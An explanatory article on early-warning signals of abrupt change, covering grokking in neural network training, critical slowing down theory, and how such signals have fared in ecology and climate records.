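# Internal measurements as early warnings of sudden behavioural change during neural network training

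## What would count as an early warning in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. A network usually improves gradually, but sometimes its behaviour changes abruptly. For example, a network that has only memorised its examples may begin to answer new ones correctly, or a language model may pick up a skill within a few hundred updates. The weights change throughout training, so researchers have looked for quantities inside the network that shift before the behaviour does. Candidates include the overall size of the weights and the number of directions that the network's internal activity occupies.

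The question is whether any internal measurement reliably changes before the behaviour does. This matters for safety because testing for a dangerous ability reveals it only once the model has it. Earlier notice would give developers time to pause the run or examine the model more closely. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) treats the unpredictability of new abilities as a safety problem in its own right.

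### Steps, loss and accuracy

At each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The loss measures this error. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the examples, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The value of −log *p* is 0 when *p* is 1 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

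Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the correct answer gets the highest probability, so a smooth rise in *p* can show up as a jump in accuracy. Some sudden gains in language models arise this way. Researchers also hold back part of the data from training. They measure training accuracy on the examples that shape the weights and test accuracy on the held-back ones. A network with high training accuracy and low test accuracy has memorised its training examples. At intervals, researchers save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can make any measurement later. If they save a checkpoint every 250 steps, they can only date an event to within 250 steps.

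Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as an extra term in the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength. Some update rules shrink the weights directly instead. In a typical experiment with such a rule, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999, so after 4,000 steps each weight has shrunk to about 2% of its starting value, unless fitting the data has increased it again.

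### Grokking in one standard run

The best-studied abrupt change in training is grokking, or delayed generalisation. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that were learning tables of arithmetic. Google PAIR, a research group, calls modular addition the fruit fly of the subject. Addition modulo 97 means adding two numbers between 0 and 96 and subtracting 97 if the sum is 97 or more, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no hint that 5 comes after 4, and has to fill in the missing entries from those in its training set.

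Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1,881 of these pairs, a fifth of the table. They did this ten times, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Training accuracy reached 100% within about 500 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands more steps and then climbed to almost 100%, on average at step 14,360. Researchers usually define the memorisation step as the step at which training accuracy first passes a stated value, often 99%, and the grokking step as the step at which test accuracy first passes it. In the most famous run of Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97 and without weight decay, memorisation took under 1,000 steps and grokking took close to a million.

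Grokking appears most readily in arithmetic tasks, but Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) also found it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression.

Researchers still disagree about why test accuracy can rise after a network has already fitted its training data. Varma and colleagues argue that a network can fit the data either by storing the answers or by computing them. Storing is quicker to learn, but computing produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm. Weight decay therefore continues to favour computing after the training set is fitted, until computing replaces the stored answers and test accuracy rises.

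None of this is visible in the training accuracy, which can rise no further after the memorisation step. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 transformers with identical settings on addition modulo 97. All of them fitted the training set within 250 steps. Twenty-nine then grokked, between steps 6,500 and 21,000, and one had not grokked when training ended at step 25,000. Manir and Rupa (2026) found a far wider spread in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They ran a plain two-layer network five times on the same training pairs and recorded the same memorisation step, 2,000, every time. Four runs grokked, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000. The fifth had not grokked by step 400,000.

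The training loss is hardly more useful, since it too is close to zero by then. Truong and colleagues tried to predict the number of steps remaining from the training error and did worse than guessing the average each time. Xu (2026) observes in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never do so.

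### Recognising a new state and announcing it

Work on grokking borrows terms that physicists use for abrupt changes of state, such as the freezing of water. A control parameter is an outside condition whose slow change drives a system towards an abrupt change. When water is cooled, the control parameter is temperature. An order parameter is a measurable quantity that distinguishes the state before the change from the state after it. In this example, it is the regularity with which the molecules line up, which is low in the liquid and high in ice. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a first crystal happens to form, and then it freezes almost at once. *Grokking as a Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares a network that has memorised its data to this supercooled liquid, and the randomness of training to the chance event that starts the crystal.

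Weight decay is the usual candidate for the control parameter in neural networks. Manir and Rupa found that grokking occurs only within a narrow range of weight decay, and *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates the critical value at 0.0158 (95% interval 0.0109 to 0.0200) in one modular-addition set-up. The parallel with lowering a temperature is loose, however, because weight decay normally stays constant within a single run and the network drifts towards the change under fixed conditions. This complicates any appeal to critical slowing down, the increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances that precedes some tipping points in nature.

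An order parameter need not give any warning. For example, the alignment of molecules shows that water has frozen, but it is a poor way to predict freezing. Mehendale and Chopra found the same pattern in the effective rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. After step 4,000, effective rank fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked and by only 15–23% in those that did not, so it separates the two groups cleanly. But it is a lagging signal, because it fell most steeply about 900 steps after the grokking step.

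A leading signal changes before the behaviour does, while a coincident signal changes with it. Which kind a measurement is can depend on where the jump is said to begin. Mehendale and Chopra also counted the directions needed to keep the network's outputs nearly unchanged. For three of the four matrices they examined, this count had completed half its fall between 740 and 960 steps before the grokking step. Test accuracy had already reached about 60% by then, so the halfway point did not come before the rise in accuracy. Truong and colleagues report a leading signal on nearly the same task. Every 200 steps, they ran 512 fixed training examples through the network and computed its spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly the variation in its internal vectors was spread over the available directions. Spectral entropy dropped sharply on average 1,020 steps before the grokking step. However,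 they place the grokking step at 99% test accuracy. If accuracy rose as slowly in their networks as in Mehendale and Chopra's, it was already rising during some of those 1,020 steps.

### Four claims in "X precedes the jump"

In the simplest sense, an internal measurement gives early warning if it changes before the behaviour does. Supporting this claim requires only runs that contain a sudden change in behaviour, and Truong and colleagues found that the measurement changed first in all ten of theirs. Ten runs is a small sample, and their 95% interval for the true share of runs in which this happens extends down to 69%.

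A stronger claim is that a measurement moves *only* when a jump will follow. Testing it requires runs without a jump, because successful runs can't show whether the measurement also moves when no jump follows. When Truong and colleagues trained a plain network without the transformer's attention layers on addition modulo 41, spectral entropy fell even further than in the transformers, from 0.76 to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. Mehendale and Chopra found a similar problem with a measure of how wave-like the weights have become, which rose before the jump in nearly every transformer that grokked but also rose in all seven that never did.

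A signal may also show that a jump is coming without showing whether it will come in 500 steps or 15,000. Truong and colleagues estimate the steps remaining from the gap between the current entropy and its usual value at the jump. Their margin of error is roughly 6,000 steps either way, which is wide when the average run groks at step 14,360. Howe got much better results with 30 small language models learning to continue repeated sequences. The order in which the runs formed one known internal component almost perfectly matched the order in which they later acquired the skill, and the component gave a median of 975 steps' notice. A threshold on the training loss ordered the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe calls that a nowcast because the loss was registering the jump as it happened.

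Finally, a warning signal need not cause the change it precedes, though people often assume it does. A falling barometer is a useful warning of a storm but doesn't cause it. Only intervention can show whether a signal is a cause. Mehendale and Chopra forced the main weight matrix to have low rank from the start of training, and on average grokking came no sooner than in a matched control. Truong and colleagues blended the internal vectors of different examples to stop entropy from collapsing, and grokking came about 5,000 steps later, though they concede that the blending may have disturbed training in other ways. For monitoring, whether a signal is a cause matters mainly when the training recipe changes. In Howe's experiments with image classifiers, the weight norm predicted grokking well under ordinary training, but its median warning time fell to zero when an intervention held the norm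 at values where ordinary runs never generalise.

### Scoring an alarm

Testing whether a signal works as a warning means setting a threshold, treating the signal's first crossing as an alarm, and comparing alarms with sudden changes in behaviour across many runs. The ten runs below are invented.

| Run | Alarm at step | Jump at step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 11,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
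| C | 8,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| D | 10,500 | 10,000 | −500 |
| E | 7,000 | none | – |
| F | 12,000 | none | – |
| G, H, I, J | none | none | – |

Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the jump. It is negative in run D, where the alarm came after the jump. The true-positive rate is the share of runs with a jump in which the alarm came first, here three out of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a jump in which the alarm went off, here two out of six, or 33%. The base rate is the share of all runs that contain a jump, here four out of ten, or 40%.

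With these figures, five alarms went off when no jump was yet visible, and three of them were right. That proportion depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose that only one run in a hundred contains a jump, and that the signal's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. Among 1,000 runs, it would give advance warning of seven or eight of the ten jumps, and it would also go off in 330 of the 990 runs without a jump. About one alarm in 45 would be right.

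Detecting more transitions can mean accepting more false alarms. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested an alarm on 17 fresh runs of modular addition, five of which grokked. Their signal measures how badly a simple linear model reproduces recent changes in the network's confidence on a probe set. At their chosen threshold, the alarm caught four of the five transitions, with a median lead time of 1,068 steps, but also went off in six of the twelve other runs. A looser rule caught all five but gave eleven false alarms. A stricter rule reduced the false alarms to three but missed three of the five transitions.

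These numbers also depend on what counts as a jump. Xu requires test accuracy to stay at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row. In one run on nested brackets, accuracy first reached 98% at step 900, but it repeatedly fell below it and didn't meet the full requirement until step 11,900. Xu's signal fired at step 900, so its lead time was 11,000 steps under this definition but would have been zero if the jump were dated from the first crossing.

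"No jump" is just as hard to define, because it can mean that training stopped too soon. If Manir and Rupa had ended their runs at step 200,000, the one that grokked at step 212,000 would have counted as a run without a jump, and any alarm in it would have counted as false. Howe avoids this problem by constructing runs in which the skill cannot form however long training lasts, so any alarm is false. One way to do this is to remove from the training text all the repetition that the skill depends on.

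## Critical slowing down: why some systems give notice before they tip

Critical slowing down is unusual among early warnings because mathematics explains why it should appear before a jump. Researchers can score any measurement as an alarm without such an explanation. As a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, its everyday fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) trace the idea to the physics of magnets in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, and note that ecologists borrowed it later. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that the same few signals could precede tipping points in systems as different as fisheries, the climate and the brain.

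### From slow recovery to larger fluctuations

Let x be a system's distance from its resting state, and suppose that it returns at a speed proportional to that distance. The constant of proportionality, λ, is the restoring rate. If nothing else disturbs the system, x shrinks as exp(−λt), so about 63% of a disturbance has gone after a time 1/λ. Real systems also receive a steady stream of small random kicks, which gives the equation

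dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here dW is the random kick during a short time dt. It has a mean of zero and a variance of dt, and doesn't depend on earlier kicks. The constant σ sets the strength of the noise. The equation describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

The variance V of x follows from two opposing effects. During the time dt, the pull towards rest multiplies x by (1 − λ dt), which multiplies the variance by (1 − λ dt)², or very nearly 1 − 2λ dt. Meanwhile the kicks add σ² dt. Together these give

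dV/dt = −2λV + σ²

The variance settles at V = σ²/(2λ), where the two terms cancel, so halving the restoring rate λ doubles the variance. This happens because each kick takes longer to die away, and the effects of more kicks add up.

If x is measured twice, a time Δt apart, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of the first value survives in the second, and the rest of the second value comes from new, independent kicks. Because the variance is the same at both times, the correlation between the two measurements is also exp(−λΔt). This correlation, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, approaches 1 as λ falls to zero.

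### A fold, worked through

In the standard model of a tipping point, called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, a stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish. Its simplest equation is

dx/dt = μ − x²

where μ is the control parameter. When μ is positive, x stands still at two places, √μ and −√μ. The upper one is stable, because x falls if it is slightly above √μ and rises if it is slightly below. The lower one is a threshold, and x runs away if it drops beneath it.

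Substituting x = √μ + y into the equation, where y is a small disturbance, gives dy/dt = −2√μ·y − y². Because y is small, y² is negligible, so the restoring rate is λ = 2√μ. As μ falls towards zero, the stable state and the threshold move closer together and the restoring rate falls. They merge at μ = 0, and below zero the equation has no equilibrium, so x falls without limit. A real system usually ends up in some other stable state far from the old one.

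| μ | Stable state | Restoring rate λ | Variance (first row = 1) | Lag-1 autocorrelation, Δt = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |

More realistic equations behave similarly. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population that collapses if the harvest rate rises too far. At a harvest rate of 1, the standard deviation of the population was 0.016 and its autocorrelation was 0.76. At a rate of 2.6, just short of the collapse, they were 0.091 and 0.90.

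Critical slowing down therefore occurs before a fold even though the jump is discontinuous. Physicists may find this odd, since critical slowing down classically belongs to continuous transitions, while freezing and similar jumps are discontinuous. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain this by comparing the fold to the limit of supercooling, the point at which a supercooled liquid can no longer remain liquid. The old state loses stability gradually as it approaches that limit, and only the move to the new state is abrupt.

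However, much of the warning comes late. When μ has fallen halfway from 0.25 to zero, the variance has risen by only 41%. The restoring rate shows how far μ is from the fold, but predicting how many steps remain also requires knowing how fast μ is moving.

### Getting the signal out of a time series

Experimenters can sometimes measure the restoring rate directly by nudging a system and timing its recovery, but usually they have only a record of its natural fluctuations. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out a procedure for such records in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* and tried it on a simulated stock of grazed vegetation. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at around step 970, shortly after the rate passed the fold.

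Dakos and colleagues first cut the series at the collapse. They then removed its slow trend by drawing a smooth curve through the data and keeping only the deviations from it, because a drifting average makes neighbouring values look alike even if the system recovers as fast as ever. They calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation of the first 485 deviations, then moved this window along one step at a time and repeated the calculation until they reached the end.

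Kendall's tau summarizes the resulting curve in one number. It is the share of window pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which the later value is lower. It ranges from −1 for a curve that always falls to 1 for a curve that always rises. Tau for the autocorrelation was 0.944.

A high tau can arise by chance, because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, which makes the curve move smoothly and sometimes drift upwards. Dakos and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 surrogate series from a statistical model that imitated the original fluctuations but had no trend in its stability. They compared the real tau with the surrogate ones to get a P value, the probability of so strong a trend arising by chance. The P value was 0.001 or less for autocorrelation but 0.073 for standard deviation, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even though the system was approaching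 a fold.

These indicators also depend on the analysis settings. Autocorrelation rose whatever the window length or degree of smoothing, but the standard deviation sometimes fell when the smooth curve followed the data too closely, probably because detrending had removed the fluctuations. Measurements also have to be frequent enough for the system. In the fold example, measuring every 10 time units instead of every 1 would leave the autocorrelation at only 0.02 when μ is 0.04, so most of the approach to the tipping point would go unnoticed.

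A long record is essential. The formulas in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) imply that estimating the variance to within about 10% takes a window of about 200 recovery times. That is 200 time units in the first row of the table and 2,000 in the last, by which time μ may have changed. In the paper's model, with a 50-year window, a rise in variance became detectable only after the control parameter had covered more than half the distance to the fold. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point would have taken about 75 years of data.

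Variance was therefore the better signal in their model, while autocorrelation did better in the simulation by Dakos and colleagues. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, found no indicator that consistently outperformed the others. Dakos and colleagues also knew where to cut the series, whereas someone forecasting a live system has to decide at each step whether the rise so far is enough to act on.

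### What has to be true for the theory to apply

The analysis assumes that the restoring rate λ is constant within each window, so the control parameter must change much more slowly than the system recovers. At any steady rate of change, this condition fails close enough to a fold, because the recovery time 1/λ grows without limit as the system approaches it.

The system also has to stay near its resting state. The derivation dropped the y² term, which is reasonable only while fluctuations are small compared with the gap of 2√μ between the stable state and the threshold. In the last row of the table, the gap is 0.1. With noise of strength σ = 0.01, a typical fluctuation is about 0.02, so the formulas are still usable. With σ = 0.1, they give a typical fluctuation of 0.22, more than twice the gap, so the system would almost certainly have jumped already.

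The noise itself must be steady. If it becomes stronger, the variance rises even though the restoring rate has not changed. The autocorrelation doesn't rise in that case, which is one reason Dakos and colleagues recommend using several indicators together. *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) cautions that people can misread the usual signals when the noise is correlated over time. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) considers noise with occasional enormous shocks and no finite variance, for which the measured variance can climb just because a large shock arrives.

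Finally, researchers have to measure the right thing. A system with many variables has many restoring rates, one for each independent way a disturbance can die out, and only one of them falls to zero at a fold. A variable that plays no part in that slow recovery shows nothing unusual. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) demonstrated this with a model of juveniles, adults and their predators. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse only in the number of juveniles, and only when random disturbances affected the juveniles alone. Neither signal appeared when the same noise affected all three groups. A neural network has far more variables, so choosing what to measure is harder.

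### Jumps that come without notice

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three causes of tipping: a bifurcation such as the fold, noise, and fast change. They point out that noise and fast change can each tip a system without first making its resting state less stable, so there is no general reason to expect slowing down in these cases.

Noise can push a system over the threshold while μ is still well above zero. For weak noise, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the average waiting time for such a jump, which in the notation of the fold example is

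(π/√μ) · exp(8μ^(3/2) / (3σ²))

With σ = 0.1, this is about 14,000 time units at μ = 0.09 but only about 130 at μ = 0.04, where the variance is two and a half times its starting value. So if μ falls slowly, the system will probably jump before it reaches the bottom two rows of the table. Slowing down can still show that the system has become more vulnerable, but the timing of the jump is random. If μ is constant, the restoring rate is the same just before the jump as at the start, so there is no slowing down to detect. The freezing of supercooled water is a chance jump of this kind, and if grokking closely resembles it, slowing down need not come first.

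Fast change can tip a system without lowering its restoring rate. Suppose μ stays at 0.25 but the stable state and the threshold move upwards together at a constant speed r. If they were frozen at any moment, the restoring rate would still be 1. But x lags behind the moving stable state, and if r exceeds 0.25, the threshold overtakes x. Ashwin and colleagues show the same effect in a simple model of a planet's temperature. With a parameter controlling the speed of change set to 0.18 per year, the temperature recovered; at 0.19, it ran away.

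There is an exception when the speed itself increases gradually. In a frame moving with the stable state, the equation is an ordinary fold with μ − r in place of μ, so recovery towards that state slows as the speed rises, and Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work. They see no similar simplification when the speed varies in more complicated ways. A sudden large shock from outside can also tip the system without warning, because nothing inside it has to change beforehand.

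Chaotic systems are a harder case because they never settle at a resting state from which to measure recovery. The derivation treats a system like a ball at the bottom of a smooth valley, where λ is the curvature of the valley floor. Hastings and Wysham (2010) argue that many ecological systems have no such valley and so won't show the typical signals. In one of their models, three species in a food chain move among six patches of habitat. Their numbers fluctuate chaotically, but none dies out until a small increase in the randomness of the environment drives the top predator extinct. Neither the variance nor the lopsidedness of any population's fluctuations changes as this point approaches. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simpler chaotic model in which one standard signal, autocorrelation, rises while the other, variance, falls as predation nears the level that wipes out the prey.

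### Slowing down without a jump

The restoring rate can also fall when no jump is coming. It reaches zero when a population declines smoothly to extinction, and when a steady state gives way to small oscillations that grow gradually. It can also fall partway and then recover. In a model by Kefi and colleagues (2013), heavier grazing reduces a population smoothly, with no threshold, yet variance and autocorrelation rise to a peak before they fall again. During the rise, they can look just like the approach to a fold. A monitor that treated every such rise as a warning would raise false alarms however much data it had, because the system really does slow down.

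The warning signs can also reverse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe "critical speeding up", in which a slow change in conditions narrows the valley instead of flattening it. The system then recovers faster as the jump approaches, and variance and autocorrelation both fall, so an alarm set to detect rising values misses it.

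## How these signals have performed in ecology and climate science

Researchers have seen critical slowing down most clearly when they pushed a system slowly towards a change and measured it constantly. On ordinary monitoring data, the usual signals have done little better than chance. Much of the early evidence came from records that researchers picked because they ended in an abrupt shift, which makes the signals look more reliable than they are.

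### Eight ancient climate shifts

Before 2008, nobody had shown significant slowing down ahead of an abrupt shift in real data. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, looked for it in eight ancient climate shifts recorded in ice cores and ocean sediments. The oldest is Earth's change from a tropical "greenhouse" to a planet with ice caps about 34 million years ago, and the most recent is the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. For each record, they tracked the lag-1 autocorrelation up to the shift.

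Autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts, but the strength of the trend varied. Kendall's tau was 0.83 before the end of the greenhouse Earth and only 0.17 in the weakest case. For the three most detailed records, with 482, 591 and 2,652 data points, comparison with randomised surrogate series showed that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance. The other records were much sparser. The North African record had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart, and its estimated autocorrelation was negative, which the simple process the theory assumes cannot produce.

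Dakos and colleagues concede that four of the eight trends may well have arisen by chance. If none of the systems was slowing down, the probability of the eight results taken together was 0.003. This is evidence against all eight having arisen by chance, though a few strong records are enough to produce so low a figure. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, rechecked one of the strong cases, the abrupt warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold spell near the end of the last ice age. They varied the analysis settings and added a second method, and still found robust slowing down before the warming.

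### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers study these eight records because each ended in a shift. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that this choice biases the test, and compare it to a mistake in a Californian criminal trial. An expert witness testified that the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description was less than 1 in 12 million, and the court treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But among millions of people, several innocent ones may match. Similarly, any one system is very unlikely to collapse by pure chance, but there have been many systems, and researchers select the ones that collapsed.

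To measure the bias, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold size. They held all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching and only chance could cause a collapse. They then applied the usual early-warning analysis to the data before each collapse. In many of the 266 runs that collapsed, variance and autocorrelation rose significantly more than in otherwise identical runs that survived.

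This happens because the population is always drawn back towards its resting size, so it can reach the threshold by chance only through an unusual run of losses in quick succession. Neighbouring values in the run are similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and they lie far from the average, which raises the variance. If the run fills enough of the final windows, both measures rise even though the system still recovers from disturbances as quickly as before.

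These cases should not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because a return to normal was still the most likely outcome when the forecast was made. Boettiger and Hastings develop this point in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), showing that any large excursion raises the variance, whether or not it ends in a collapse. A forecaster who acted on every such rise would give many false alarms.

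Surrogate series don't remove the bias, because they imitate an ordinary stretch of the record rather than one that ended in an unlucky streak. Cutting the data earlier, when the system was at its resting state, would remove it in principle, but if a tipping point is approaching, the resting state is moving and nobody knows exactly where it is. Boettiger and Hastings did better with a more specific test. They fitted a model of a system drifting towards a fold, and none of the 266 estimates of the drift differed from zero. They don't consider this test immune to the fallacy either, and the only full remedy they see is a replicated experiment in which researchers count every run, not just those that collapse.

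### Ice-age jumps with no warning

Some sudden jumps in nature also seem to happen by chance. During the last ice age, the climate repeatedly jumped from a cold state to a warmer one, in what are called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of these events in a high-resolution Greenland ice core record. The waiting times between events also follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of a jump were the same every year. Ditlevsen and Johnsen conclude that noise caused the jumps, which would make them almost impossible to predict.

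The missing signal would be weak evidence by itself, because a real rise in autocorrelation is hard to detect, as the paper's simulations of an approaching fold show. The waiting times strengthen the case because they don't depend on detecting a trend in a short window.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen also insist that variance and autocorrelation must rise together. In the theory, the variance divided by the correlation time (the time over which fluctuations persist) equals σ²/2, which depends only on the strength of the noise. If autocorrelation rises while variance stays flat, the noise must have weakened at exactly the rate needed to offset the expected rise in variance. They consider this too much of a coincidence, so they reject the claim by Dakos and colleagues that autocorrelation alone can signal a tipping point.

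Strong noise can sometimes produce a different warning, called flickering. If a second stable state already exists, noise may push the system into it briefly several times before the system moves there for good. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years that began more than a thousand years before Africa's last wet period ended, and a similar pattern around 379,000 years ago. But flickering also makes it hard to date the shift itself, so the lead time is uncertain.

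### Lakes, with and without an experiment

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to test the theory under ideal conditions. Small plankton-eating fish dominated their experimental lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass. Over two summers the team added 42 more. The bass bred, producing about 1,280 young by late August 2009. As bass became more common, the small fish declined, larger zooplankton took over and the amount of algae began to swing widely. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which tracks algae, every five minutes. For comparison, the team took the same measurements in a nearby lake that bass already dominated, which they left unaltered.

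In the summer of 2009, chlorophyll became much more variable in the experimental lake than in the reference lake. For about a month, the recovery rate of chlorophyll in the experimental lake was close to zero and its autocorrelation was close to one. The two lakes came to resemble each other only around mid-August 2010, more than a year later. Both lakes had the same weather, so weather is unlikely to have caused the signals.

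But that year of notice is measured to the end of the change. By the summer of 2009 the bass were already breeding and the food web was reorganising, so the signals appeared during a slow transition, not before it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not test whether anyone could have reversed the shift after seeing the signals. The result also comes from a single lake. The method needs intense and continuous measurement, which may be impractical elsewhere, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*.

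Most lakes have much poorer records. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, collected plankton counts from nine long-monitored lakes and averaged them by month and by year. They counted a change as the kind the theory describes only if plankton shifted abruptly both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients. The data also had to cluster around two levels and show signs that both could occur under the same conditions. Only four of the 18 cases (plant and animal plankton in each lake) qualified, although several others had changed abruptly. Individual types of plankton gave 44 time series that led up to a qualifying transition and 242 that did not.

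The test favoured the methods, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data processing that helped each one most on the transitions. Even so, the best method, which pooled several types of plankton and added new data step by step, classified only 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Both 95% intervals include 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The classic approach, which analyses one series at a time in a moving window, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data.

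Part of this failure may come from the choice of measurements, since some types of plankton may play no part in a lake's slow recovery. The labels are also uncertain, because observation alone cannot prove that a shift was a fold bifurcation. But a lake manager would face the same difficulties. Genuine thresholds may also be uncommon. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, cites an extensive meta-analysis that could rarely detect them. If they are uncommon, a larger share of alarms would be false.

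### Classifiers trained to recognise tipping points

Researchers have also trained neural networks to learn warning signs from many time series, each labelled by whether a tipping point follows. The trained network then estimates the probability of a transition in a new series. Few real records have reliable labels, so most of this work relies on simulations. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that such classifiers detect tipping points in artificial data but have been tested very little on real data.

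In one such test, O'Brien and colleagues applied two versions of a classifier called EWSNet to the lake data. One version was trained on rescaled data.

| Version of EWSNet | Data | Correct on series with a transition | Correct on series without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 20% |
| Unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 6% |
| Scaled | Monthly | 12% | 77% |
| Scaled | Yearly | 8% | 97% |

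The unscaled version detected most transitions only because it predicted one in almost every series. At its yearly rates, 44 series with a transition and 242 without would produce about 39 correct alarms and 227 false ones. About 15% of the alarms would be right, no better than choosing series at random. The scaled version missed nearly every transition.

O'Brien and colleagues used EWSNet without the further training its developers recommend, on data that resemble the target system. That training might well improve the results, but producing the data requires a good simulation of the particular lake. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the classifier would then reveal anything that the simulation could not.

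### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The most prominent dispute concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt helps the water sink by making it denser, so a weaker circulation, which brings less salt north, may weaken further. This feedback could give the circulation two stable states, with the inflow of fresh water as the control parameter. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation's strength began only in 2004, so for earlier decades researchers use a "fingerprint", such as a pattern of sea-surface temperatures that tends to vary with that strength.

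*Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2021) reported signs of slowing recovery from disturbances in indirect indicators of the circulation's strength. Boers estimated the restoring rate with a method that allows for noise whose character changes over time. He found evidence that the circulation had lost stability, but did not estimate when it might collapse.

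In 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse. As a proxy for its strength, they used the temperature anomaly of the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the global anomaly to remove the effect of general warming. The proxy's variance and autocorrelation left their normal range around 1970. To forecast the date of collapse, they assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold and that the control parameter had moved towards it at a constant rate since 1924.

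For the simple fold, the variance V equals σ²/(4√μ), where μ is the control parameter and σ the strength of the noise. Rearranging gives

μ = (σ²/4V)²

so estimates of V and σ from each window yield an estimate of μ. (Their version includes an extra constant for the time scale, which doesn't affect where μ reaches zero.) They drew a straight line through these estimates and extended it to μ = 0, which it reached in 2057. A second method fitted the whole model to the data at once and gave 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, had judged a collapse this century very unlikely. The date also depended on the fingerprint. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global anomaly once instead of twice, it moved to 2123, with an interval reaching 2288.

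In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Boers, objected to the dating. They applied the second method to 10,000 simulated series from a system that cannot tip. The series contained only a trend and noise that became more strongly correlated over time, yet the method gave a tipping date for every one, because it assumes that a fold is coming and estimates only when. A close fit to the data does not make the date reliable either. The method fitted series from a slightly more complex model of the circulation about as well as it fitted the real fingerprint, but the dates it estimated for them were systematically too early.

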